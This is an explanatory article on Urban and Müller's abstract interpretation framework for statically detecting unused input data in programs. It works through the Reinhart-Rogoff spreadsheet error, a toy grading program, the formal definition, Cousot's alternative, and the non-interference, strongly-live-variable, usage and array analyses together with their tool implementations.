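# Caterina Urban and Peter Müller's framework for detecting unused input data

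## The problem of silently ignored data, and the background to the method

Input data usage analysis is a way of finding, from a program's code alone, input data that cannot affect the program's result. Caterina Urban and Peter Müller, both then at ETH Zurich, introduced it in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, presented at the European Symposium on Programming (ESOP) in 2018. The paper defines unused inputs mathematically and describes several automatic analyses that look for them. It refers to Simon Wehrli's 2017 master's thesis at ETH, *Static Program Analysis of Data Usage Properties*, for some details that did not fit.

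A program that skips part of its data usually runs to the end and prints a plausible answer, so nobody has a reason to look for a bug, as they would after a crash. Urban and Müller think this kind of error is especially likely in data science, where data passes through long chains of modules that read, filter and merge it, any of which can drop something. In the slides for their talk, they say that most errors occur in this preparatory stage, and they list accidentally unused data alongside mislabelled, duplicated and wrongly converted data.

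Urban points out in *Static Analysis for Data Scientists* (2023) that data scientists spend most of their time programming but are not professional developers, and that they have little incentive to test code they regard as single-use. Her example of the harm this can do is from the autumn of 2020, when a technical mistake in data processing kept nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases out of the UK's official figures for about a week, and Public Health England could not send the contact-tracing alerts for them.

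### A spreadsheet that left out five countries

The case in Urban and Müller's own introduction comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which sorted the postwar years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP and compared average growth across the groups. Growth averaged 4.1%, 2.8% and 2.8% in the three lower groups. Where debt exceeded 90% of GDP, it averaged −0.1%. Supporters of austerity made much of that drop: Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan for the US cited no other evidence on what high debt does to growth, according to Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

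These three economists, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had tried and failed to reproduce the result from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online. In April 2013, three years after publication, Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, which revealed the mistake. The formulas for the postwar averages covered rows 30 to 44, but the list of countries ran to row 49, so the averages left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

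The slip mattered less than one might expect. Austria and Denmark had no postwar years with debt above 90% of GDP, and Reinhart and Rogoff had deliberately left out the only such years for Australia and Canada. The short formula therefore removed only Belgium from the group everyone cared about, though Belgium accounted for 25 of the 96 annual observations left after those omissions. Herndon and colleagues put the correct average growth for that group at 2.2%, and the spreadsheet error alone lowers it to 1.9%. Most of the remaining gap to the published −0.1% comes from the deliberate omissions combined with the weighting, which gave New Zealand's one remaining year (1951, with growth of −7.6%) as much influence as nineteen British years.

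In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the coding error and found the same effect of 0.3 percentage points. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) called the error minor and defended the weighting as normal practice in international finance. The two sides still disagree about the paper, but they largely agree on the size of the coding error.

Urban and Müller use the episode only as motivation. They did not analyse the spreadsheet, and their prototype tool reads a limited subset of Python. The episode still fits their problem well, because replacing Belgium's growth figures with arbitrary numbers would not have changed the published averages. The years that Reinhart and Rogoff omitted on purpose had no effect on the postwar averages either. A tool that reports unused data would therefore have to report both omissions, and a person would have to decide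 which was a bug.

As far as Urban and Müller knew, no earlier static analysis had targeted programming errors in data science code. The closest prior work, on spreadsheets, looked for errors in the data but did not check the code that processes it.

### The grading program

Urban and Müller illustrate their ideas with a nine-instruction toy program that should print whether a student has passed three school subjects. Every variable is either true or false. The inputs `english`, `math` and `science` record whether the student passed each subject, and `bonus` records whether the student has a bonus that can make up for a failure in mathematics or science. The only output is `passing`.

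```
 1  english = input()     # did the student pass English?
 2  math = input()        # did the student pass mathematics?
 3  science = input()     # did the student pass science?
 4  bonus = input()       # does the student have a bonus?
 5
 6  passing = True
 7  if not english: english = False   # mistake: should change passing
 8  if not math: passing = bonus
 9  if not math: passing = bonus      # mistake: should test science
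10
11  print(passing)
```

Lines 1 to 4 read the inputs, and line 6 sets `passing` to true. Line 7 should set it to false for a student who failed English, but the programmer typed `english` instead of `passing`. The line therefore sets `english` to false only when it is already false, which changes nothing. Line 8 is correct: a student who failed mathematics passes only with the bonus. Line 9 should apply the same rule to science, but because of a second typing mistake it tests `math` again and repeats line 8.

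The remaining program prints true if the student passed mathematics or has the bonus, and false otherwise. The values of `english` and `science` do not affect the result. A student with no bonus who failed both of those subjects still gets a pass by passing mathematics.

Such a bug is easy to miss by testing. The four inputs allow sixteen combinations, and correcting both typing mistakes changes the printed answer for only four of them. A programmer who tries out a handful of students may well see nothing odd. (Even the corrected program has a fault. A student who fails both English and mathematics but has the bonus will pass, because line 8 overwrites the verdict from line 7. An analysis of unused data would not find this one, since the corrected program does use all its inputs. It uses one of them wrongly.)

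### Static analysis, or why it is safe to round up

One could run the grading program on all sixteen combinations of inputs. This is infeasible for a program that reads a large table of measurements, and a program with a loop might never finish on some inputs. Static analysis instead computes facts about all possible runs of a program from its code, without running it.

Whether a program behaves as it should is mathematically undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer the question with a correct yes or no. Urban describes a way around this in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (2025). The analysis approximates the program's behaviour and returns either "yes, the property holds" or "unknown".

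In the slides for her defence of that work, a French post-doctoral qualification, Urban illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €27.95 and €4.85, which comes to €78.60. This is hard to add up mentally, but it is easier to round each price up to the next ten and add 10, 40, 30 and 10 to get 90. The true total cannot be higher than the rounded one, so a shopper with €100 can prove that the bill is within budget without knowing the true total.

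Suppose the shopper has only €80. The rounded total is too high, so the quick method gives a warning. This is a false alarm, because the shopper could afford everything. With €75, the method would give the same warning, and the warning would be right. The shopper cannot tell the two situations apart without doing the exact sum, so the second possible answer is "unknown" and not "no".

Rounding up is an over-approximation, and it makes the method *sound*: whatever the method claims to have proved is true, though it may fail to prove some true things. Rounding down would make the method unsound. The total would come to 50, and a shopper with €60 would wrongly conclude that they could afford the shopping. A method that never gives a false alarm is *complete*. Exact addition is both sound and complete, but the exact calculation is generally infeasible for programs, so designers of analyses usually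 keep soundness and try to minimise false alarms.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a mathematical theory of approximating what programs do. It replaces an exact description of everything a program can do with a coarser one that a computer can calculate, and proves that the coarser description still covers every possible behavior. A standard choice is to record only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. Urban's documentation for *Lyra*, the prototype tool that implements the 2018 analyses, includes a small program that reads a whole number `a`, sets `b` equal to `a` if `a` lies between 1 and 9, and otherwise sets `b` to 0. The number of possible inputs is unlimited, but an analysis that uses ranges needs to examine each branch only once. One branch gives `b` a range from 1 to 9, the other gives it the value 0, and the combined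 range is 0 to 9.

If the program then divided by `b + 1`, the divisor would lie between 1 and 10, so the analysis would have proved that no run divides by zero. The analysis can also raise false alarms, as with the shopping bill. If `b` could only be −1 or 1, the range would be −1 to 1, which includes 0. The analysis would then warn that dividing by `b` might cause an error, even though `b` is never 0.

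A sound analysis reports an input as unused only if it has proved that the input has no effect on the result. The programmer then only has to decide whether the omission was intended. However, the analysis may miss some unused inputs, so a program with no reports against it may still ignore data.

### Questions about one run and questions about two

We need two more notions to state precisely what such an analysis should prove. A *trace* is one complete run of a program, written as the sequence of states it passes through, where a state records the values of all the variables at one moment. In the trace for the student who passed only mathematics and has no bonus, `passing` becomes true at line 6, and line 7 replaces one false value with another. The tests at lines 8 and 9 have no effect because `math` is true, and the run ends with `passing` still true. A trace can also go on forever if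 the program gets stuck in a loop.

The *outcome* of a trace is the values of the output variables when the run ends, or "never ends" if it does not. "Never ends" counts as an outcome because if a program finishes for one value of an input and loops forever for another, that input makes a difference, even if the program prints the same thing every time it finishes.

Many of the properties that people want to prove about programs, such as "the program never divides by zero", concern traces one at a time. One can check each trace separately, and a single bad trace refutes the claim. This is also why over-approximation works well for these properties. If a set of traces includes all the real ones and perhaps some spurious ones, and none of them divides by zero, then none of the real ones does.

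"The result does not depend on `science`" is a different sort of claim, because no single trace of the grading program could confirm or refute it. A run in which the student failed science but passed overall looks suspicious, but the bonus might explain it. Checking the claim requires comparing runs that differ only in the initial value of `science`. The sixteen possible inputs form eight such pairs, and in each pair both runs print the same answer. For `math`, the answers can differ. Without a bonus, a student who passed mathematics gets true and a student who failed it gets false, whatever happened in the other subjects. One such pair is enough to show that the program uses `math`. Computer scientists call properties of whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. Urban notes that most research on static analysis has dealt with simpler properties of individual runs.

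The best-known property that compares runs is *non-interference*, which comes from computer security and was formulated by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982. When a program's variables are divided into private and public ones, non-interference holds if the private inputs have no effect on the public outputs, so that someone who sees only the public results learns nothing about the private inputs. For instance, a payroll program that publishes the number of employees should publish the same number whatever the salaries are. To check this, one compares two runs that differ only in the salaries.

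Non-interference applies directly to unused data. If `science` is labelled private and everything else public, non-interference means that `science` has no effect on `passing`. This is desirable in security, but in the grading program it is the bug. Security researchers had already built many analyses for proving non-interference, and Urban and Müller could draw on them. They also needed a more general property, because a program that makes random choices can reach several outcomes from the same inputs. "Possibilistic" versions of non-interference covered such programs, but Urban and Müller knew of none that also treated never ending as an outcome.

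## What it means for an input to be unused, and how to prove it

### The definition

An input is unused, in Urban and Müller's sense, if every outcome that the program can reach with one value of it is an outcome that the program can also reach with every other value, all other inputs being equal. To write this as a formula, let $T$ be the set of all traces of a program, $V$ the set of values that a variable can take, and $i$ an input variable. For a trace $\sigma$, let $\sigma[0]$ be its initial state, $\sigma[0](i)$ the value of $i$ in that state, and $\sigma[\omega]$ the outcome. Then

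$$\text{unused}_i(T) \;\stackrel{\text{def}}{=}\; \forall \sigma \in T,\ v \in V:\ \sigma[0](i) \neq v \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma' \in T:\ \sigma'[0] \neq_i \sigma[0] \;\wedge\; \sigma'[0](i) = v \;\wedge\; \sigma[\omega] = \sigma'[\omega]$$

where $\neq_i$ means that two initial states differ in $i$ and agree on every other variable.

An input $i$ is unused if, for every run and every value that $i$ did not have in that run, there is a second run that starts with this value of $i$ and the same values for everything else, and reaches the same outcome. We can call the second run a partner of the first. If even one run lacks a partner for one such value, $i$ is used.

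In the grading program, each of the sixteen runs has a partner that differs only in the value of `science` and gives the same answer, so `science` is unused. `math` is used because the program prints false for a student who failed mathematics and has no bonus, but never prints false when `math` is true.

Urban and Müller define the outcome of a finished run as its whole final state, and the formula equates these states. Read literally, this would make `science` count as used, because the program never overwrites it, so two runs that start with different values of `science` also end with different values. They evidently do not intend this, because their worked examples compare only `passing`, and so does the grouping of traces on which their proofs rest. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) replaced the equals sign with a symbol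 that means "has the same outcome", although Urban's later restatements go back to the equals sign. Below, two runs have the same outcome if they end with the same output values or if neither ends.

The formula has the shape "for every run there is another run" because some programs make random choices. Without random choices, it would be enough to require that runs that differ only in $i$ have the same outcome. A program that ignores its input and prints the result of a coin toss fails this shorter condition, because it can print heads when the input is true and tails when it is false. It satisfies the longer condition, because both results are possible for either input. Urban's course slides *Static Analysis for Data Science* (2024) give the shorter condition for neural networks and the longer one for programs in general. Properties of the longer form are harder to prove, and *Coinductive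 Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) develops a framework for proving them about programs with inputs, outputs and random choices.

### Hard cases

Urban and Müller modify the grading program to show what the definition does with a loop:

```
passing = True
while not english: english = False
```

If `english` is true, the program skips the loop and ends with `passing` true. If `english` is false, the loop keeps setting it to false and the program never ends. So `english` is used, because the program cannot reach the outcome "`passing` is true" when `english` is false.

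The next two cases are not in the paper, but they follow from the formula. Suppose a program reads a true-or-false input, prints it 99% of the time, and prints its opposite otherwise. The input is unused because either value can produce either answer, and the definition does not depend on their probabilities. This holds even though anyone who sees the answer can usually guess the input correctly. The result also depends on how one models the random choice. If the program reads a random number as a second input, the first input is used, because flipping it while holding the random number fixed always flips the answer.

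Suppose a program reads a patient's year of birth from two files that always agree, then prints "done" whatever the year. If $T$ contains only runs in which the files agree, no run has a partner, because a partner would have to differ in exactly one of the two years. Both inputs therefore count as used, although neither affects the output. This error is less worrying than the previous one because it only hides an unused input. One can avoid it by adding runs with mismatched years to $T$ or by changing the two inputs together. Urban, Christakis and colleagues change inputs together for categories such as gender, which a neural network may receive as several numbers that cannot vary independently.

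### Why ordinary over-approximation fails

Adding spurious traces is safe when the property concerns one trace at a time, but for unused inputs it can produce false proofs.

To see how, write a run as t…f if the input in question starts as true and `passing` ends as false, and likewise for the other combinations. The grading program has these kinds of run:

- for `science`: {t…t, t…f, f…t, f…f}
- for `math`: {t…t, f…t, f…f}

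The set for `math` lacks t…f, a student who passes mathematics and fails overall. If an analysis over-approximates this set by adding that kind of run, the result looks exactly like the set for `science`, an unused input. The spurious run supplies the missing partner, so the analysis would wrongly conclude that the program ignores `math`.

Urban and Müller present the same problem in the opposite direction. They start from the set for `science`, remove t…f, and find that `science` has become used. A property is *subset-closed* if, whenever a set of traces has it, every subset of those traces has it too. Ordinary over-approximation is sound for such properties, because the real traces are a subset of the computed ones. "Input $i$ is unused" is not subset-closed, so the usual argument breaks down. (The shorter condition for programs without random choices is subset-closed, since removing runs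 cannot create a pair that disagrees.)

The abbreviated sets above leave out the other inputs, which is harmless in the grading program but can be misleading elsewhere. If a program printed whether `science` and `bonus` were equal, its set for `science` would also contain all four kinds of run, even though changing `science` alone would always change the answer. The full definition holds `bonus` fixed, so it correctly counts `science` as used.

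### Sorting the runs by outcome

Urban and Müller's solution is to replace the single set of traces with a set of groups, one for each outcome. They call this the *outcome semantics*, where a semantics is a mathematical description of what a program does. For the grading program it consists of the runs that print true, the runs that print false, and the runs that never end:

- for `math`: { {t…t, f…t}, {f…f}, ∅ }
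- for `science`: { {t…t, f…t}, {t…f, f…f}, ∅ }

The last group is empty because the program always ends. The group of runs that print false contains only one value of `math`, so `math` is used. Both non-empty groups for `science` contain both values. Across all four inputs there are sixteen runs, and the four that print false are those in which `math` and `bonus` are both false. These four include every combination of `english` and `science`. The twelve runs that print true also include every such combination for each of the other three settings of `math` and `bonus`. Hence `english` and `science` are unused.

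Theorem 2 of the paper states that this check is exact. A program does not use a given set of inputs if and only if those inputs are unused within every group. This holds because a run and its partner have the same outcome by definition, so splitting the runs by outcome never separates them.

Replacing one set with a set of groups also makes over-approximation safe again. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the collection of all sets of traces in which the given inputs are unused. Originally, the program's set of traces had to be a member of $\mathcal{N}$, whereas now the program's groups must form a subset of $\mathcal{N}$. An over-approximation may contain groups that the program does not have, but it must also contain all the program's real groups, unaltered. If the whole approximation lies inside $\mathcal{N}$, so do the real groups. For `math`, any valid approximation must contain the real group {f…f},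 which is not in $\mathcal{N}$. An analysis can still put the spurious run t…f in an extra group, but it can no longer add that run to the real group to bring it into $\mathcal{N}$.

The second step is to discard everything that happens between the start and the end of a run. This gives the *dependency semantics*, which keeps only pairs of an initial state and an outcome. In the same shorthand, with the input's initial value first and the final value of `passing` second, it is:

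- for `math`: { {⟨t, t⟩, ⟨f, t⟩}, {⟨f, f⟩}, ∅ }
- for `science`: { {⟨t, t⟩, ⟨f, t⟩}, {⟨t, f⟩, ⟨f, f⟩}, ∅ }

By Theorem 4, this description is also sound and complete for deciding which inputs a program uses. It loses nothing relevant, because the definition does not depend on intermediate states.

Two sets-of-sets semantics already existed, but neither suited Urban and Müller's framework. In Mastroeni and Pasqua's hierarchy, a single set can contain both terminating and non-terminating runs, which Urban and Müller needed to keep separate. The semantics of Assaf and colleagues can verify only subset-closed properties.

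### Building the groups backwards

Theorems 1 and 3 show how to construct the two semantics step by step, without first having the full set of traces. The construction starts from the final states, grouped by output, and works backwards through the program.

In the grading program, the group for the answer false starts out as all states in which `passing` is false. Line 9 copies `bonus` into `passing` if `math` is false. Just before line 9, the group therefore consists of the states in which `math` is true and `passing` is false, together with the states in which `math` and `bonus` are both false. Going back past lines 8 and 7 does not change this description. Line 6 sets `passing` to true, which eliminates the states with `math` true. This leaves the four states found above, in which `math` and `bonus` are both false and `english` and `science` can have any value.

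Endless runs need the opposite treatment. The construction starts with the assumption that every state might lead to an endless run, and each step discards states that cannot. In the example with the loop, it discards the states with `english` true and keeps those with `english` false. The standard theorems for transferring such a construction from traces to pairs did not cover finished and endless runs together, so Urban and Müller treated them separately and joined the results.

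Later analyses can approximate this construction one program statement at a time. In principle, it can be computed exactly if every variable is either true or false, although the number of initial states doubles with each variable. For programs in general, no algorithm can always decide whether an input is used. If one existed, it could also decide whether any program Q that reads no input finishes. We would write a new program that reads `x`, runs Q if `x` is true, and then prints "done". The input `x` is unused if Q finishes and used if Q runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program finishes for every program. Cousot (2019), in *Abstract Semantic Dependency*, reaches the same conclusion about dependency from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

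### Cousot's alternative

Patrick Cousot, who co-founded abstract interpretation, published that paper a year after Urban and Müller's. He wanted a notion of dependency adaptable to different purposes, and his definition gives different answers from theirs on some programs.

In Cousot's definition, a variable `y` depends on the initial value of `x` at a program point if there are two runs that start with the same values except for `x`, and `y` takes different sequences of values at that point. The sequences must differ at a position where both have a value, so there is no dependency if one just stops earlier than the other.

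This rule excludes differences in timing. In the program `while (x > 0) x = x - 1`, the starting value of `x` determines how many times the loop runs, but an unrelated variable `y` has the same value each time, so `y` does not depend on `x`. The rule also excludes what Cousot calls empty observations, where one of the two runs never reaches the point. In the loop on `english`, `passing` therefore does not depend on `english`, because one run reaches the end with `passing` true and the other never gets there, so there are no two values to compare. Under Urban and Müller's definition, however, `english` is used.

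Cousot's definition also detects some dependencies that Urban and Müller's misses. One of his examples is a program that loops forever, subtracts 1 from `x` on each pass, and adds 1 to `y` if `x` reaches zero. `y` eventually increases if `x` starts above zero and never does otherwise, so `y` depends on `x`. Under Urban and Müller's definition, every run of this program has the same outcome, "never ends", so the program uses none of its inputs. Their definition suits a script that reads data and prints a result, but poorly suits a program meant to run indefinitely, such as a server. It also ignores running time as long as the program finishes. An input that turned a one-second run into a one-hour run would still be unused if the answer stayed the same.

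Cousot excludes timing and empty observations, which he calls "an arbitrary choice" that follows tradition in compilers. He notes that people in security often count an empty observation as an observation, and that whether timing matters depends on the application. Replacing his test for a difference with plain inequality of the sequences would include both timing and empty observations.

Cousot also criticises Urban and Müller's method. He thinks that their semantics is too specialised and that dependency needs no special version of abstract interpretation. One can put the program's whole set of traces $T$ into a collection with one member, $\{T\}$. Requiring $T$ to belong to $\mathcal{N}$ then becomes requiring $\{T\}$ to be a subset of $\mathcal{N}$, and over-approximation is sound again. This is correct, so sound over-approximation does not depend on grouping by outcome. Urban, Christakis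 and colleagues start from the one-member collection and derive the outcome semantics from it. The grouping is still useful because it breaks the problem into a separate check for each outcome. Cousot grants that reducing traces to a relation between start and end makes dependency easy to define.

He conjectures that his scheme can express the other notions of dependency in the literature, if one varies what counts as the past, the future and a difference between them. As stated, though, the scheme always tests for two runs with different pasts and different futures, and his programming language has no random choices. The coin-tossing program has two such runs, so the scheme would report a dependency where Urban and Müller's definition would not.

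### Urban's assessment in 2025

Urban later negated the 2018 formula to define when an input is *used*, in the critical summary of her work that she submitted for her post-doctoral qualification. An input is used if some outcome becomes impossible when that input has a certain value and the other inputs stay the same.

In Urban's view, the treatment of endless runs and random choices distinguishes the definition from the usual ones, notably those in security. Cousot cites an earlier logic for proving independence that also takes non-termination into account, so the combination is more distinctive than the treatment of endless runs alone. Urban also calls the framework unifying because it covers notions of dependency from several fields, and she credits it with starting a large body of later research, including her work on neural networks.

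In the same chapter, Urban says she will discuss the limitations of each of five selected papers. She notes that the neural-network analysis is still limited to fairly small networks, but she names no limitation of the 2018 theory. The program that prints its input 99% of the time suggests one. The definition can establish that an input rules out no outcome, but such an input can still largely determine which outcome occurs.

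## Four analyses and what each detects

No algorithm can compute the dependency semantics for every program, so Urban and Müller approximate it. They show that two existing analyses, one from computer security and one from compilers, can already prove that some inputs are unused. They then derive a more precise analysis and extend it to arrays. All of them work through the text of a program one statement at a time. We can compare the first three on the part of the grading program that comes after the inputs:

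```
6  passing = True
7  if not english: english = False
8  if not math: passing = bonus
9  if not math: passing = bonus
```

The right answer is that `english` and `science` are unused, while `math` and `bonus` are used.

### Non-interference analysis

The security analysis simplifies one by Assaf and colleagues. It moves forwards through the program and keeps a list of "clean" variables, whose current values do not depend on any private input. To look for unused data, we label all four inputs private, so at first only `passing` is clean.

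After an assignment, the variable on the left is clean if the expression on the right contains only clean variables or constants. Conditions need a separate rule because of *implicit flow*, which occurs when a variable tested in a condition influences the variables changed under that condition. In line 8, `passing` depends on `math`, although no assignment copies `math`. So if a condition contains a variable that is not clean, the analysis removes from the list every variable that either branch can change.

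Line 6 gives `passing` a constant value, so `passing` stays clean. Line 7 tests `english`, which is not clean, but the line can change only `english`. Line 8 tests `math` and can change `passing`, so `passing` is no longer clean. The analysis now shows only that at least one of the four inputs may matter.

Repeating the analysis with one private input at a time gives more information. If only `english` or only `science` is private, `passing` stays clean to the end. If only `math` or only `bonus` is private, line 8 removes `passing` from the list. Four runs give the right answer for every input. Urban and Müller consider this cumbersome for a program that reads a lot of data, because each input needs its own run.

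A more serious problem is that the analysis ignores non-termination. Consider again the program that sets `passing` to true and then runs `while not english: english = False`. The loop never changes `passing`, so the analysis would report `english` as unused, even though `english` determines whether the program ends. Theorem 5 of the paper therefore guarantees soundness only for programs that always terminate. (A program that never terminates is harmless here, because it uses none of its inputs and the worst the analysis can do is fail to notice.)

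### Strongly live variables

Compilers use live variable analysis to find the variables whose current values a program may still read before overwriting them. A stricter version counts a variable as *strongly live* only if it appears in an assignment to another strongly live variable, or in any statement other than an assignment, such as a condition. All other variables are *faint*.

This analysis works backwards from the output variables. At an assignment to a live variable, it removes that variable from the live set and adds the variables on the right-hand side. It skips assignments to faint variables. At a conditional, it combines the live sets from both branches and adds every variable in the condition.

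For the grading program, the live set starts as `passing`. Line 9 adds `bonus` and `math`, and `passing` stays because the program may skip the assignment. Line 8 changes nothing. In line 7, the assignment to `english` has no effect on the set because `english` is faint at that point, but the condition makes `english` live. Line 6 overwrites `passing`, which leaves `english`, `math` and `bonus`. The analysis proves that `science` is unused, but it cannot prove the same of `english`.

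The crude treatment of conditions has an advantage. Every variable in a loop condition counts as live, so the analysis correctly declines to clear `english` in the looping program. Theorem 6 states that the analysis is sound even for programs that may not terminate. (The paper's rule for loops needs a small repair for this to hold. As printed, it covers exactly one pass through the loop body, whereas a loop may run many times or not at all. Repeating the rule until the live set stops growing, and keeping the variables that were live after the loop, fixes this.)

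### The usage analysis

To clear `english`, an analysis has to recognise that the condition in line 7 controls nothing of importance. Urban and Müller's own analysis does this by keeping track of how statements are nested. It resembles the analyses behind program slicing, a technique for extracting the statements that can affect a chosen variable. It also works backwards, and it gives each variable one of four values:

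- **U** (used): the program may use the variable at the current level of nesting.
- **B** (below): the program may use the variable, but only outside the current block.
- **W** (overwritten): the current block overwrites a variable that the program may use later.
- **N** (not used): the program does not use the variable.

At the end of the program, the output variables have the value U and all others have N.

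If `x` is U or B at an assignment `x = e`, the variables in `e` become U, and `x` becomes W unless it also appears in `e`. If `x` is N or W, nothing later depends on the assignment, so the analysis skips it.

The analysis handles a condition after working backwards through the body. If any variable is U or W at that point, the body has read or overwritten something that matters, so the variables in the condition become U.

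Without a way to separate the body from the rest of the program, this test would always succeed, because `passing` is U below line 7 whatever the body of line 7 does. The analysis therefore keeps a stack of tables. When it enters a body, it puts a copy of the current table on top of the stack and changes each U in the copy to B and each W to N. Assignments to a variable marked B still matter, but B does not trigger the test. When the analysis leaves the body, it merges the copy with the table underneath. Variables that are still B or N get their old values back, and those that have become U or W keep their new ones. Each further level of nesting adds one table to the stack.

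Here is the whole procedure for line 9, with the variables at N left out:

| Step, going backwards | Table for the body | Table underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Start below line 9 | | `passing` U |
| Enter the body | `passing` B | `passing` U |
| Process `passing = bonus` | `passing` W, `bonus` U | `passing` U |
| Process the condition `not math` | `passing` W, `bonus` U, `math` U | `passing` U |
| Leave the body | | `passing` W, `bonus` U, `math` U |
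| Combine with the case where the program skips the body | | `passing` U, `bonus` U, `math` U |

In the last step `passing` goes back to U because a student who passed mathematics keeps the earlier value of `passing`.

Line 8 is identical and changes nothing. At line 7, the analysis enters the body with `passing`, `math` and `bonus` at B and the other two inputs at N. The statement `english = False` assigns to a variable at N, so the analysis skips it. Because no variable is U or W, the condition has no effect and `english` stays at N. If the programmer had typed `passing = False` as intended, `passing` would have become W and the condition would have made `english` U.

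Line 6 overwrites `passing`. A single run correctly marks `math` and `bonus` as U and `english` and `science` as N at the top of the program.

Like the security analysis, this one misses the effect of `english` in the looping program, and Theorem 7 guarantees soundness only for programs that terminate. Urban and Müller suggest either marking the variables in every loop condition as U, or running a separate termination analysis and marking only the variables in loops that it cannot prove to end. Both remedies would handle the looping program, but as stated, both would fail if `while True` appeared under `if not english`. The loop condition would contain no variable to mark, so the analysis would still report `english` as unused.

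The results for the grading program are as follows:

| Analysis | `english` | `science` | `math` and `bonus` | Sound without termination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference, all inputs together | not cleared | not cleared | not cleared | no |
| Non-interference, one input at a time | unused | unused | may be used | no |
| Strongly live variables | may be used | unused | may be used | yes |
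| Usage analysis | unused | unused | may be used | no |

### Finding the unused part of an array

Data-science programs usually keep their data in lists and tables. Urban and Müller combine their usage analysis with a method by Patrick Cousot and colleagues that divides an array into consecutive segments, because an analysis that treated the array as one variable would have to mark all of it as used once the program used one element. Each segment gets one of the four values U, B, W and N. The segment boundaries can be expressions such as `i` or `i + 1`, so the analysis works even when the array's length is unknown.

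Their example decides whether a student has passed on the basis of an array of grades, where a grade below 4 is a fail:

```
1  failed = 0
2  i = 1                                 # mistake: should be 0
3  while i < len(grades):
4      if grades[i] < 4: failed = failed + 1
5      i = i + 1
6  passing = 2 * failed < len(grades)
```

Array positions start at 0, so the loop skips the first grade. A student with grades 2 and 5 has failed half the exams and should not pass, but the program counts no failures and sets `passing` to true.

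The analysis starts with a single segment, in which all grades are unused. Line 6 makes `failed` used. Going backwards through the loop body, the analysis finds that `grades[i]` determines whether `failed` changes, so it splits the array into three segments:

- from 0 up to but not including `i`: unused
- position `i`: used
- from `i + 1` to the end: unused

The loop may run again, so the analysis goes through the body again. Going backwards past `i = i + 1` replaces `i` with `i + 1` in the boundaries, so the used position becomes `i + 1`. The test on `grades[i]` then adds position `i` again. Further repetitions would add `i + 2`, `i + 3` and so on without end. To make the analysis stop, a step called widening gives up some precision and merges the later segments into one that runs to the end of the array. Everything before `i` is then unused, and everything from `i` onwards may be used.

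Finally, line 2 replaces `i` with 1. The unused segment now covers position 0, the grade that the program ignores. If `i` correctly started at 0, the segment would run from 0 to 0 and be empty, so the analysis would report nothing.

The spreadsheet formula in "Growth in a Time of Debt" had an error at the other end: it stopped too early. The steps just described would not catch the equivalent mistake in a loop. If line 3 stopped five grades before the end, widening would still extend the used segment to the end of the array, so the analysis would count the five skipped grades as possibly used.

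The analysis also loses precision when it cannot express an index exactly. In Urban and Müller's example, it determines only that the result of the assignment `i = i * j` is 0 or 1. It then has to treat both positions as possibly used, and loses the information that everything before `i` was unused.

### "Unused" is proved, "used" is not

When one of these analyses marks an input as unused, and its conditions on termination hold, the input is proven to be unused. An input marked as used may still be unused. For example, in the assignment `r = x - x`, where `r` is the output, the result is always 0, so `x` is unused by the definition. But `x` appears in an assignment to a used variable, so both the strongly live variable analysis and the usage analysis mark it as used. They do the same for a column of data that a program multiplies by a weight that is always zero.

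Urban and Müller say this happens because both analyses look at whether a variable appears in the text that defines another variable. Going further would require examining how the values themselves depend on each other. For this they propose using *abstract dependencies*, which concern properties of values, such as whether a number is odd or even. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and others developed the notion.

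Abstract dependencies can prove that an input is used, but not that it is unused. If an analysis proves that changing `x` can change whether `r` is odd or even, then `x` can change `r`, so the program uses `x`. But with `r = 2 * x`, the result is even for every whole number `x`, yet `r` still depends on `x`.

An analysis of this kind would complement the existing ones. Together they would prove some inputs unused and others used, and leave the rest undecided, including `x` in `r = x - x`. A programmer would then have fewer inputs to inspect. Urban and Müller left this analysis to future work. Cousot derived a static analysis from his own definition of dependency, but it too computes only *potential* dependencies. Knowing whether each input is used would still not show how much it matters, which Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) later set out to measure.

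### The tools

Urban and Müller implemented the usage analysis and its array version in Lyra, which cannot handle user-defined classes. They report no experiments with Lyra in their paper.

Ferreira (2021), in *Towards Automated Checking of Input Data Usage with Facebook Infer*, adapted the usage analysis to Infer, Facebook's static analyser for Java, C, C++ and Objective-C. Infer translates these languages into a common intermediate language, so one analysis could in principle serve them all, but someone has to specify what counts as input and output in each language. Ferreira did this only for Java.

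Ferreira also replaced the stack with a single table and two extra values, which record whether a variable was U or W before the analysis entered a body. As written, these rules track only one level of nesting. When the analysis leaves an inner conditional, a variable can return to U too early and make the outer condition look used. The analysis would then miss some unused inputs but would not produce false reports. Ferreira found no such errors in the test programs with nested conditionals.

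These tests used ten small programs from Lyra's own collection, 248 lines in all, which Ferreira converted from Python to Java by hand. The Infer version produced 16 reports, all of which Ferreira counted as correct. Some of the programs have no output, so the analysis treats all their variables as unused. Ferreira describes the resulting reports in the text as expected false positives, although the results table lists none. The two tools behaved similarly, and the Infer version took 0.19 seconds per program on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for Lyra.

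The results on real software were much worse. The Infer version produced 371 reports on 40 files from a graph data science library for the Neo4j database, all of them wrong. It produced another 25 on three files from Ananas Desktop, a data analysis tool, and these were also all wrong.

A sound analysis would have made none of these 396 errors, so they reflect problems in the implementation. Some came from calls to external packages that the tool did not model, and others from methods that change an object without returning anything. A typical case is a Java constructor that stores its argument in a new object. The tool reported the argument as unused because it treated only returned and printed values as output. The experiment gives little evidence of how common unused data is in real programs, but it shows that much of the work is in modelling libraries and outputs correctly.

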